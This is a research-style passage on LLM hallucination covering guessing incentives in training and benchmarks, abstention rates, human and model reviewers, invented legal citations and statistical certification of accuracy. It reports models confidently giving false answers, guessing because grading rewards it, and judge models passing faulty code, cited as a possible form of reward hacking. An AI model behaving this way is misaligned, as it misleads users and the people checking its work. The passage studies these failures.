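Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than those behind leading assistants. The best test on larger models is in Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. They had four frontier models answer 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the software kept the first answer. Otherwise, it counted the model as abstaining, or declining to answer.

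The table shows percentages of all the questions, except in the last column. The shares of wrong answers follow from the published scores.

| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check | Wrong among answers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 | 29% |
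| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 | 37% |

This check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models, but only a third of Claude Opus 4.5's. Claude had declined about a third of the questions without the check, so it had probably already withheld many of the guesses that a second answer would have exposed.

Even with the check, between one in eight and more than one in three of the remaining answers were wrong. SimpleQA's questions are deliberately obscure, so the error rate on an airline's ordinary questions would be much lower. But the results show that frontier models still repeat many false answers. Asking ten times instead of twice would probably catch more guesses, using five times the compute, but it wouldn't catch a falsehood that the model gives every time.

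### Why training and grading reward guessing

According to Kalai and colleagues, models guess for two reasons, one in pretraining and one in the way developers grade the finished model.

In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Some facts follow patterns that it can learn, such as spelling. Birthdays don't, so a model that has never seen a particular birthday can only produce a plausible date. Kalai and colleagues connect this to a simpler task, in which a classifier decides whether a statement is valid. They prove that:

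error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid answers, E is the number of plausible wrong ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is about 0.005. If the model's probabilities would misclassify 10% of such statements and δ is close to zero, the model must err at least 19% of the time when generating answers.

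A second result estimates how many facts a model has to guess. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many items in a sample appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. Kalai and Vempala derived an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which didn't allow "I don't know" as an answer.

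Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual grading discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average and an abstention scores zero, so guessing always has the higher average score. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

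OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini above gpt-5-thinking-mini, although o4-mini was wrong nearly three times as often. If the leaderboard also subtracted a point for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4.

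Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty for an error. To make it answer only when its confidence is above a threshold t, the grader deducts t/(1 − t) points for each error. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. At 60%, it can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain.

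The 2026 paper tested this on the same four frontier models. When the question stated a one-point penalty for errors, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. With stated penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models had negative scores, so each would have done better by never answering. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Telling a model to answer only when it is certain evidently helps, but a company can't rely on the model to apply the threshold accurately.

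### Replies to this account

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the idea that models guess because of rewards. The paper argues that a model doesn't choose between answering and abstaining, because it only ever computes the next token. On this view, incentives can change the style of the output but can't stop the model from generating.

This is right about the mechanism, but it doesn't refute the practical claim, because "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens that training can make more likely. One of OpenAI's two models abstained 1% of the time and the other 52%, which shows how much this behaviour can change. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of grading.

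A more serious gap in the evidence, noted in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), is that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and the reward for answering, but don't separate them by experiment. The survey of benchmarks shows that the tests reward guessing, but not how much of a model's guessing comes from developers' efforts to do well on those tests.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a rival explanation, that confident errors come from training on human ratings, since raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. If this is correct, changing the benchmarks would leave some confident errors in place. The same paper cites a proof that no language model can be right on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could avoid errors by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and saying "I don't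 know" to everything else, although such a system would not be very useful.

### How often models abstain

How often a model declines to answer depends heavily on the question. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species of microbe and allowed them to answer "NA". They did so 66% of the time on average, but the rate of made-up answers ranged from 0.5% to 92% across models. GPT-5 rejected 97.5% of the names, the smaller GPT-5 nano rejected 99.5%, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 did worst.

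GPT-5 was far less cautious on SimpleQA, where it declined only about 7% of the questions and got 44% wrong. The microbe prompt offered "NA" as an answer, while the standard SimpleQA prompt does not. Invented names are also easier to reject than questions about obscure but real people and events, which a model may half remember. OpenAI similarly notes that a model that knows no Māori can decline a question in the language, while one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough. A model that answered "NA" to everything would also have had a perfect score on the invented microbes.

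A better measure of restraint is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly. On SimpleQA without the consistency check, this share works out to about 97% for Gemini 3 Pro, 92% for Grok 4, 86% for GPT-5 and 48% for Claude Opus 4.5. Most of these models nearly always gave an answer even when they didn't know the correct one.

AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark that uses a similar measure, covers some later models. The website Live in the Future lists its rates as 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are second-hand, and the questions differ from SimpleQA's, so they don't measure how much each company's models have improved. They suggest that even leading models vary widely in how readily they admit ignorance. A company that wants its assistant to do so should measure this separately from accuracy,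 with the prompt it will use for customers' questions.

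## Who or what catches confident falsehoods in use?

If a model gives a wrong answer and no automatic check stops it, whoever or whatever receives it next has to catch the error. That could be the user, an expert, a second model, a program that looks up evidence, or an outsider with a reason to look, such as the opposing side in a lawsuit. What each can catch depends largely on what they can compare the answer with. A customer who asks an airline about refunds usually doesn't know the rule, while a lawyer who receives an opponent's brief can search a database for every case it cites.

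### Users

Users can learn to distrust a bad assistant, but only if they find out when it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people 30 hard questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. The participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for, so that it was always right, always wrong or right half the time.

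The table shows how often the assistant convinced people.

| | Assistant with a perfect record | Assistant that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Participants didn't see the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

Jones and colleagues treat the two figures in the bottom row as a tie, so the figures show that people who saw only the assistant's arguments couldn't tell a good assistant from a bad one, not that they preferred the bad one. Participants tended to rely on the assistant from the start, and relied on it less only after seeing evidence of mistakes. Arguing for the truth made the assistant more convincing only to participants who were already very confident in their own answer. In a separate experiment with feedback, participants trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

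The questions were so hard that a pilot group got 47% right, about the same as guessing, and participants weren't allowed to look anything up. The assistant was also trying to persuade them, which a customer-service assistant normally isn't. But a customer who asks about an unfamiliar refund rule is much like the participants who weren't shown the correct answers. Jake Moffatt learned the correct answer when Air Canada refused the claim, after Moffatt had paid for both flights.

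Reference links can raise trust in an answer without supporting it, though they could also help readers catch falsehoods. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a randomised experiment with 4,927 people representative of US adults. Participants read AI search results on topics such as vaccine schedules and gun control, and rated how accurate, complete and trustworthy the results were. Adding reference links raised trust as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. Participants who trusted the results more clicked more but spent less time evaluating them.

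Some results had coloured highlighting showing the AI's confidence in each passage. The highlighting lowered trust whether the confidence was high or low, so it didn't simply steer people towards the more reliable passages. This experiment measured trust, not how well people find errors when they look for them, but a reader who trusts an invented reference has little reason to look.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators notice fewer errors when answers are more fluent and plausible, that phrases such as "I am sure" raise trust, and that people trust longer answers more even when they are less accurate. In a survey for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had encountered hallucinations, and 58% of those named poor content quality as the main sign. Confident falsehoods lack that sign. People who rely on it will notice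 clumsy errors and may conclude that they are good at spotting errors in general.

### Experts who receive wrong advice

An expert knows more than a typical user but may still accept a machine's wrong suggestion over their own judgement, a tendency called automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that measured this bias in 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for one group and planted errors in three of the six for the other.

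Three physicians who didn't know which group each doctor was in scored the answers. Doctors given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. Only half of the second group's cases came with erroneous advice, so the drop in those cases was probably larger. If the second group matched the first on the three unaltered cases, its top diagnosis was correct in only about 62% of the altered ones. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, although they didn't have to.

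The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the 14-point gap may reflect lost help rather than deference to bad advice. A doctor who ignored every planted error would still have missed the correct advice that the other group got.

A later study avoids this problem because it recorded each doctor's answer before and after the advice, and the errors were the AI's own. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors working in dermatology answered 16 questions each. The doctors then saw an answer from CORA, an assistant that retrieves and cites medical texts. They rated whether each source supported CORA's answer and gave their own final answer.

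With CORA's help, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, a large net benefit. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. But when CORA was wrong, the doctors ended up with the right answer only about a third of the time. In the published counts, CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In 48 of these, the doctor started with the right answer and kept it 31 times. In the other 44, the doctor's first answer was wrong too, and none of them ended with the right one. CORA alone was right in 87.5% of decisions, more often than the doctors were with its help.

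When a doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor was more likely to give up the correct answer if CORA's citations seemed to support the wrong one. Doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the citations at random, so the questions with persuasive citations may have been harder. Still, the doctors had instructions to judge the support separately from whether the answer was correct, and probably read the sources more carefully than they would in a busy clinic.

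Showing the reasons for advice doesn't necessarily help either. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect. Expert review also takes time. In a trial described in the same paper, doctors using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer.

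Experts may also overlook details they aren't looking for. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), specialists reviewed a model's answers to questions about scholarly papers. Invented citation details were common, but the specialists noticed them rarely and only by chance, as when one saw a mistake in their own name. When they later worked through a list of error types, some kinds of hallucination were among the errors they identified most often. Such a checklist takes little effort to use, but it only directs the expert's attention and doesn't supply the correct facts.

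### What NOHARM measured

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study of medical advice that looks at the quality of whole treatment plans. Its cases come from questions that general doctors had sent electronically to specialists at Stanford. The researchers took 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and rewrote them to protect patients' identities. They then made ten variants of each by changing details that shouldn't affect the advice, so the 2026 version has 1,100 tasks.

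For each case, the team listed actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for a total of 4,249 across all cases. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it that way. In one case, a patient with melanoma wanted to continue taking nivolumab after a severe reaction to it. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and consulting the oncologist. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the weaker advice to go ahead with extra medication and monitoring.

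The main results cover 20 language models and four clinical tools that retrieve medical sources. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm if a doctor followed the advice as written. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, so even a perfect detector of false statements would have missed most of them. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following any model's advice.

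A language model graded the answers. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, but it often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it, which may have inflated the share of omissions. The rates also describe difficult cases chosen for a benchmark, not everyday practice.

The study included a crossover trial in which 101 US physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources and no AI, two with GPT-5.4 available in a chat window, and two with any resource they liked. The score was an F1 that weighted errors by severity. One omission that could cause severe harm counted as much as 24 omissions with only mild consequences.

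Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but their plans with AI still scored below those of leading models working alone. Many hardly used the assistant, and those who used it sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case. They often left out its good suggestions. Adopting all of its recommendations would have raised their scores above GPT-5.4's.

This trial measured the overall quality of the plans, not whether physicians detected false statements. The researchers planted no errors and didn't count how many of GPT-5.4's mistakes the physicians noticed. A physician who rejected a false claim could get the same score as one who never saw it. The results are good evidence that AI helps general doctors write better plans, but they don't show that a doctor's review makes the AI's statements reliable.

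### Second models and their own errors

A second model can read every answer at little cost. In NOHARM, Wu and colleagues had models review their own plans, pass them along a chain, or write separate plans for another model to combine. Involving a different model raised the score by an average of 2.6 percentage points over self-review. The gains depended on a strong model doing the final review, and some combinations did worse than the best single model. These scores, too, measured the quality of the plans.

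An answer can also influence the model that judges whether it is correct. Asking the judge to reason step by step doesn't help much if it has already seen the answer. In earlier work by Zhou, a judge that reasoned step by step after seeing the answer accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. That rate fell to 1.2% with commit-first judging, in which the judge solves the problem and records its own solution before comparing it with the answer.

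To judge a reply about refunds this way, an airline would first ask the judge for the deadline. If the judge wrote "30 days", the software would reject a reply of "90 days". But if the judge made the same mistake as the reply and wrote "90 days", the false reply would pass. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) tested this weakness on short computer programs, where hidden tests can show whether each program works.

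Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 versions of each program, in 12 rounds of eight. An evaluator scored each version, basing half the score on tests and half on the judgment of Claude Opus 4.8. The two best versions in each round were the starting point for the next. A version counted as a false pass if it scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. The table shows how many of the 96 versions were false passes in each of two runs.

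| Task | Ordinary judge | Commit-first judge |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Read durations written as text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the first task, the winning program merged the intervals 1–2 and 3–4 into 1–4, although they don't touch. The ordinary judge found the faulty line, correctly described what it did, and gave that as a reason for a perfect score. Commit-first judging fixed this because the judge's own solution happened to be right. On the second task, the judge's solution wrongly accepted badly formed durations, so programs with the same fault matched it and passed.

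Gozel also found a cheap way to predict where the method would fail, by asking the judge to solve each task three times and testing its solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the interval task once in three attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved it every time, and as an ordinary judge it gave only 4 false passes out of 96. Neither model ever solved the duration task. The tests cost about 15 pence for the larger model and 3 pence for the smaller. A company could do the same by asking a judge its customers' most common questions and marking the answers against the company's rules.

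The experiment used only four tasks, and on two of them the generator wrote correct programs from the start, so there was nothing to detect. Repeatedly selecting programs that the judge rates highly also tests it harder than a single reply from an assistant does. But the basic limit applies to any judge that works from memory, although Tan and colleagues' results suggest that a judge with different knowledge should share fewer of the assistant's errors.

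Companies that use a standard judge probably don't get the benefit of commit-first judging. Gozel examined the default settings and examples in eight popular evaluation frameworks. Of the 24 judges for which the method made sense, none used it, and nine used the step-by-step version that Zhou had found ineffective.

### Tools that look up evidence

A lookup tool can supply a fact that both the assistant and the judge lack. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) tested what a model does with such a fact after it has committed to an unsupported answer.

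The tasks used tables of five candidates. In one type, a candidate qualified only if every field was "yes", and the model had to decide whether exactly one candidate did. One value was missing. The instructions defined missing values as unknown, not false, and the model could look the value up with a single tool call. In 33 of 512 responses, Qwen3-32B named a winner without enough evidence. In one of these, it first reasoned that the missing value could let a second candidate qualify, then ruled that candidate out because it couldn't confirm the value.

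Bronder went back to the exact point at which each of the 33 claims occurred and continued the conversation in three ways:

- When the tool returned a value that ruled out the claim, the model withdrew it in all 33 cases.
- When the tool returned a value that supported the claim, the model kept it in all 33 cases.
- When the tool replied but gave no value, the model changed none of its answers.

The three replies had the same format and length, so the new information must have caused the corrections, rather than the extra turn. Even with 33 successes out of 33, the true success rate in this set-up could be as low as about 91%, at 95% confidence.

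A separate experiment tested an automatic rule on 64 cases in which the missing value mattered. When the model gave a definite answer without looking the value up, a program tried every value the field could have. If the correct answer depended on the value, the program triggered a lookup. This happened for 21 answers, of which ten were wrong and eleven were right by luck. After the lookups, the model corrected all ten and kept the other eleven, so the number of correct answers rose from 54 to 64. The rule used about two extra tool calls for each error corrected.

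These are the best results of any reviewer in this section, but the conditions were the easiest. A field marked which fact was missing, and the tool always returned the truth. A sentence about refunds has no such field, so software would first have to work out which claims need checking, and it might then find an outdated page. When Khan and colleagues let a model check claims by web search, it also refused to write many articles based on true claims. Bronder's results come from artificial tasks and one setup of Qwen. A Gemma 4 setup used the tool in all 512 responses and made no unsupported claims, so the rule had no errors to repair.

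### Invented cases in court

Lawsuits provide the best public record of outsiders catching AI errors, because each side has a reason to check the other's filings. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, collects court decisions that deal with invented citations and other false material from AI. His collection contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

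Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-hallucinated material. Its table lists the party, the AI tool, the type of error and the penalty, but not who discovered the error. Individual cases show that opponents and judges have both caught errors and missed them.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case, a passenger's lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented. After the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the decisions, the passenger's lawyers submitted supposed copies, also from ChatGPT, and the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. *Beyond the Mirage*, a New York State Bar Association article, reports that opposing counsel in another New York case, *Flycatcher*, found 13 fake citations and eight real cases with made-up quotations. Charlotin records that the tribunal identified the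 invented case in a Canadian trademark dispute involving Monster Energy.

Opposing lawyers don't always check. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in which opposing counsel learned of the fabricated citations only after the court demanded an explanation. In *Elizondo v. City of Laredo*, the court urged lawyers to be more diligent because errors might otherwise "persist undetected" and affect the outcome. The ABA Journal reports a California appeal in which both counsel and the trial court missed an AI hallucination.

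Nobody knows how many invented citations go unnoticed, so we can't use these cases to calculate what share judges or opposing lawyers catch. Most of the 2,334 cases involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) puts 64% of 100 entries in that group and 18% in a group involving lawyers, but some entries are only suspected or disputed. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, analysed 114 US cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or small firms. This may reflect fewer resources for checking, but the analysis didn't compare these cases with a matching sample of filings without errors.

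The number of new cases has been falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. But Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found in *Who Checks the Citations?* that ChatGPT's models had not improved steadily. On 92 legal drafting tasks, GPT-5.1 invented or mismatched 6.6% of its citations, compared with 1.2% for the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Newer models may well be better. Errors may also be getting harder to notice, since a real case cited for the wrong point doesn't stand out in a database search.

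Checking can be expensive. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* wrote that the opposing party "wastes time and money in exposing the deception". Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that a court in Illinois ordered a law firm and one of its partners to pay a combined $59,500 to the firm that had discovered their fake citations. People without lawyers often can't afford commercial legal databases. The Free Law Project, the nonprofit that published Hicks's guide, has free tools that let anyone check citations against court records, but automatic checks still miss many subtler errors. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026), for example, GPT-5.4 missed 40% of the wrong page references in citations taken from court opinions and 18% in citations taken from briefs.

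### Combining the reviewers

The reviewers' tasks differ too much to rank their results, but the table shows how much those results depend on the evidence each reviewer had.

| Reviewer | Evidence available | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| User without feedback | Own knowledge | An assistant that had always been wrong convinced users 48% of the time | Up to five minutes per question |
| Doctor | Medical training and cited sources | Right final answer after 31 of 92 AI errors | Reading and rating each source |
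| Commit-first judge | Its own solution | False passes fell to zero on one task and rose on another | One solution per task, plus the comparisons |
| Lookup tool with an automatic rule | A correct record | Model corrected 10 of 10 wrong, unsupported answers | 21 tool calls |
| Opponent or judge in court | Court records and legal databases | 2,334 known cases, with an unknown number missed | $59,500 in one case |

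A company would probably use several of these reviewers in sequence. A hospital might run a groundedness checker and a second model before a doctor sees the answer. The experiments above tested only parts of such a sequence: doctors using an assistant that cited sources, models reviewing other models' plans, and one model with a lookup tool. None measured how many false answers got past both an automatic accuracy check and the doctor or customer who read the answers next.

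The result could be worse than separate tests suggest, for two reasons. The reviewers may miss the same errors, for example if the assistant, the judge and the doctor all rely on an outdated guideline. A doctor who sees that an answer has passed a check may also look at it less carefully. This second effect is plausible because Chanda and colleagues found that doctors gave up correct answers much more often when a source seemed to support the assistant. A hospital could test for it by including some false answers that the checker had passed and showing the checker's verdict to a random half of the doctors.

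## What would it take to certify factual accuracy?

A hospital that tested its whole sequence of reviewers would learn how many false answers got past them in that test. A certificate must also cover answers that nobody has checked. To judge one, a buyer needs to know five things, shown here for an airline's assistant.

| Part of the certificate | Airline's version |
|---|---|
| Population of questions | Refund questions that customers type in English |
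| Definition of an error | A statement that contradicts the fare rules in force that day, or a missing deadline |
| Bound | Fewer than 1% of answers contain an error |
| Confidence level | 95% |
| Period and version | Version 12 of the assistant, from 1 March to 31 May |

A measured error rate can depend more on how errors are defined than on which assistant is tested. After Saturn's test of financial questions, a vendor could have quoted an error rate of 57% by counting every failure, or 3 to 4% by counting only invented rules. The choice of test questions also matters, since questions written by the airline's staff may be clearer and easier than the ones customers ask.

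### How many answers to check

Suppose the airline draws n answers at random, experts check them all, and none is false. If the true error rate is p, the probability of such a clean sample is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. The limit is 1% with 300 clean answers and 0.1% with 3,000. At five minutes per answer, an expert would need 25 hours to check 300 answers and 250 hours to check 3,000.

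A single error in the sample raises the number of answers needed, as the exact calculation for a 1% bound shows.

| Errors found | Answers needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The assistant has to be much better than the bound to pass reliably. If its true error rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of getting all 300 sampled answers right. The airline must also choose the sample size in advance and report every attempt. An assistant that is wrong 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing the 300-answer test by luck, and about a 50% chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

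The formula assumes that the sampled answers are independent. Asking thirty questions in ten wordings each gives 300 answers, but an assistant that gets a deadline wrong in one wording will probably get it wrong in all ten. Such a sample may support a bound closer to 10% than to 1%.

### Wrong labels and new questions

Experts who check the sample make mistakes too. If they miss a share m of the false answers, a clean sample supports a bound of only 3/[n(1 − m)]. When the assistant CORA made an error, doctors using it still ended with the right answer about a third of the time. If the airline's experts likewise missed about two-thirds of false answers, 300 clean answers would support a bound of about 3%. The airline can estimate m by adding known false answers to the sample, although these may be easier to spot than real errors.

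Marking true answers as false also distorts the error count. Experts who do this for 1% of true answers will report about three errors in 300 answers from a perfect assistant. Rechecking flagged answers can remove these false alarms, but it can't catch false answers that the experts marked as true.

Even a perfectly labelled sample measures accuracy only for the mix of questions it was drawn from. Suppose 95% of the airline's questions are routine, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 5% concern cancelled flights, with an error rate of 10%. The overall rate is 0.98%, just inside the bound. If a storm raises the share of cancellation questions to 30%, the overall rate rises to 3.4%, even though the assistant hasn't changed. A new fare rule can raise the error rate even more, because every answer that relied on the old rule becomes false on the same day. The airline therefore needs a fresh sample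 after any change to the model, the rules or the help pages, and regular samples in between to catch changes in what customers ask.

### What one checker adds, and what a second one adds

An automatic checker lowers the error rate that the airline has to certify. The detector described earlier, with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate, cuts the share of false answers from 10% to 2.4%. Out of 10,000 answers, 1,000 of them false, it passes 8,300, of which 200 are false.

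How a second checker with the same error rates would change the 2.4% depends on how much its mistakes overlap with the first checker's. If its mistakes are independent, it catches 160 of the remaining 200 false answers and wrongly flags another 810 true ones. That leaves 40 false answers among 7,330, or 0.5%. If it makes the same mistakes, it flags nothing new and the rate stays at 2.4%. The rate can rise to 2.7% if the two checkers miss the same false answers but raise different false alarms, because the second one then removes only true answers.

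Real checkers probably fall between these cases. Suppose that neither checker can detect the error in 100 of the 1,000 false answers, perhaps because both learned it from the same websites, and that their other mistakes are independent. Then 111 false answers get past both, and the residual error rate is 1.5%, three times what it would be if all their mistakes were independent.

Some evidence suggests that different judges miss largely the same errors. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a paper from Amazon, An, Bayless and colleagues had language models judge whether statements followed from written policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone wrongly approved 35 of the 558 statements that didn't follow. When three judges had to agree, they still approved 30. If the three had missed errors at the same rate but independently, they would be expected to approve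 fewer than one. Wrong labels in the benchmark could explain part of this, since good judges would all disagree with the same wrong label.

The airline doesn't have to estimate the overlap if it samples only answers that have passed every check, because the 3/n rule then applies to the answers customers receive. Even with two independent checkers, an assistant with a residual error rate of 0.5% would fail the 300-answer test about four times in five.

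### Conformal factuality

Checking a sample leads to a bound for whatever the assistant happens to produce. Conformal factuality works the other way round. The company chooses a target, such as 90% of answers with no false claims, and the software deletes doubtful claims until the answers meet it. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced the method, which has five steps:

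1. Collect n typical questions, have the model answer them, and split each answer into claims.
2. Have people label each claim as correct or incorrect.
3. Give each claim a confidence score, for example by counting how often it reappears when the model answers the same question five more times.
4. For each answer, record the score of its highest-scoring false claim. A threshold at that score would remove every false claim in the answer.
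5. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the acceptable failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up. In every future answer, delete the claims that don't score above this threshold.

Suppose an airline has nine labelled answers and accepts a failure rate of 20%. The threshold is the eighth-lowest score, because ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8. If the scores are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the threshold is 0.7.

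If the next answer comes from the same source as the first nine, the score of its highest-scoring false claim is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions among them. In eight of those positions it is no higher than the threshold, so the software is guaranteed to delete every false claim at least 80% of the time. This holds even if the scores are useless, but the software then meets the target by deleting nearly everything.

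The argument needs exchangeability, which means that if the old and new questions were shuffled together, no one could tell them apart statistically. It also needs correct labels. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in earlier work by crowd workers. They counted a claim as correct if reference material supported it, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that material.

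The guarantee also differs from the certificate at the start of this section because the 80% is an average over all the sets of nine answers the airline might have collected. An unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low. In tests that used half of 50 answers to set the threshold and the other half to check it, the share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Much of that spread probably comes from the small number of test answers.

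### How much text survives

The first results were encouraging. When Mohri and Hashimoto applied the method to GPT-4's biographies of little-known people, it removed roughly half of the claims, and the share of biographies with no false claims rose from about 25% to about 80%. In one biography, it removed a Canadian journalist's date of birth and award nominations but kept the career history. On ordinary search questions, it removed a quarter of the claims and raised accuracy by about 15 points.

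Stricter targets remove many more claims. In Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, a 90% target on medical questions left only 24% of the claims on average, or 39% after the researchers improved the scores. For a question about how often people need the shingles vaccine, the 90% target removed almost the whole answer, while a 63% target kept nearly all of it. Cherian and colleagues therefore propose letting the target vary, so that each answer keeps most of its claims and comes with its own probability of being correct, usually between 50% and 85%. A patient might reasonably prefer this to getting almost no answer, but few hospitals would accept a 63% probability as certification.

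They also found that the guarantee holds only on average across topics. Filtered answers were less reliable on subjects that were probably rare in the model's training data, and more reliable on others. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) reports better reliability for subgroups when the threshold depends on features of the question.

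Newer models haven't removed this drawback. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) filtered answers from GPT-6 Luna and the older Llama 3.1 8B, both of which could search for documents several times before answering. The table shows the results for a 95% target.

| Model and question set | Answers with any text left | Claims kept | Non-empty answers with full support |
|---|---|---|---|
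| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 51% | 43% | 96% |
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 17% | 11% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 60% | 39% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 39% | 27% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 21% | 12% | 91% |

The method counts an empty answer as a success because it contains no false claims. On Natural Questions, 83% of GPT-6 Luna's filtered answers were empty, and 89% of the rest were fully supported. This gives a success rate of about 98%, well above the target, but one in nine of the answers a customer could read contained an unsupported claim. Before filtering, about one in three answers did. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports two cases in which only 78% and 72% of the non-empty answers were fully supported.

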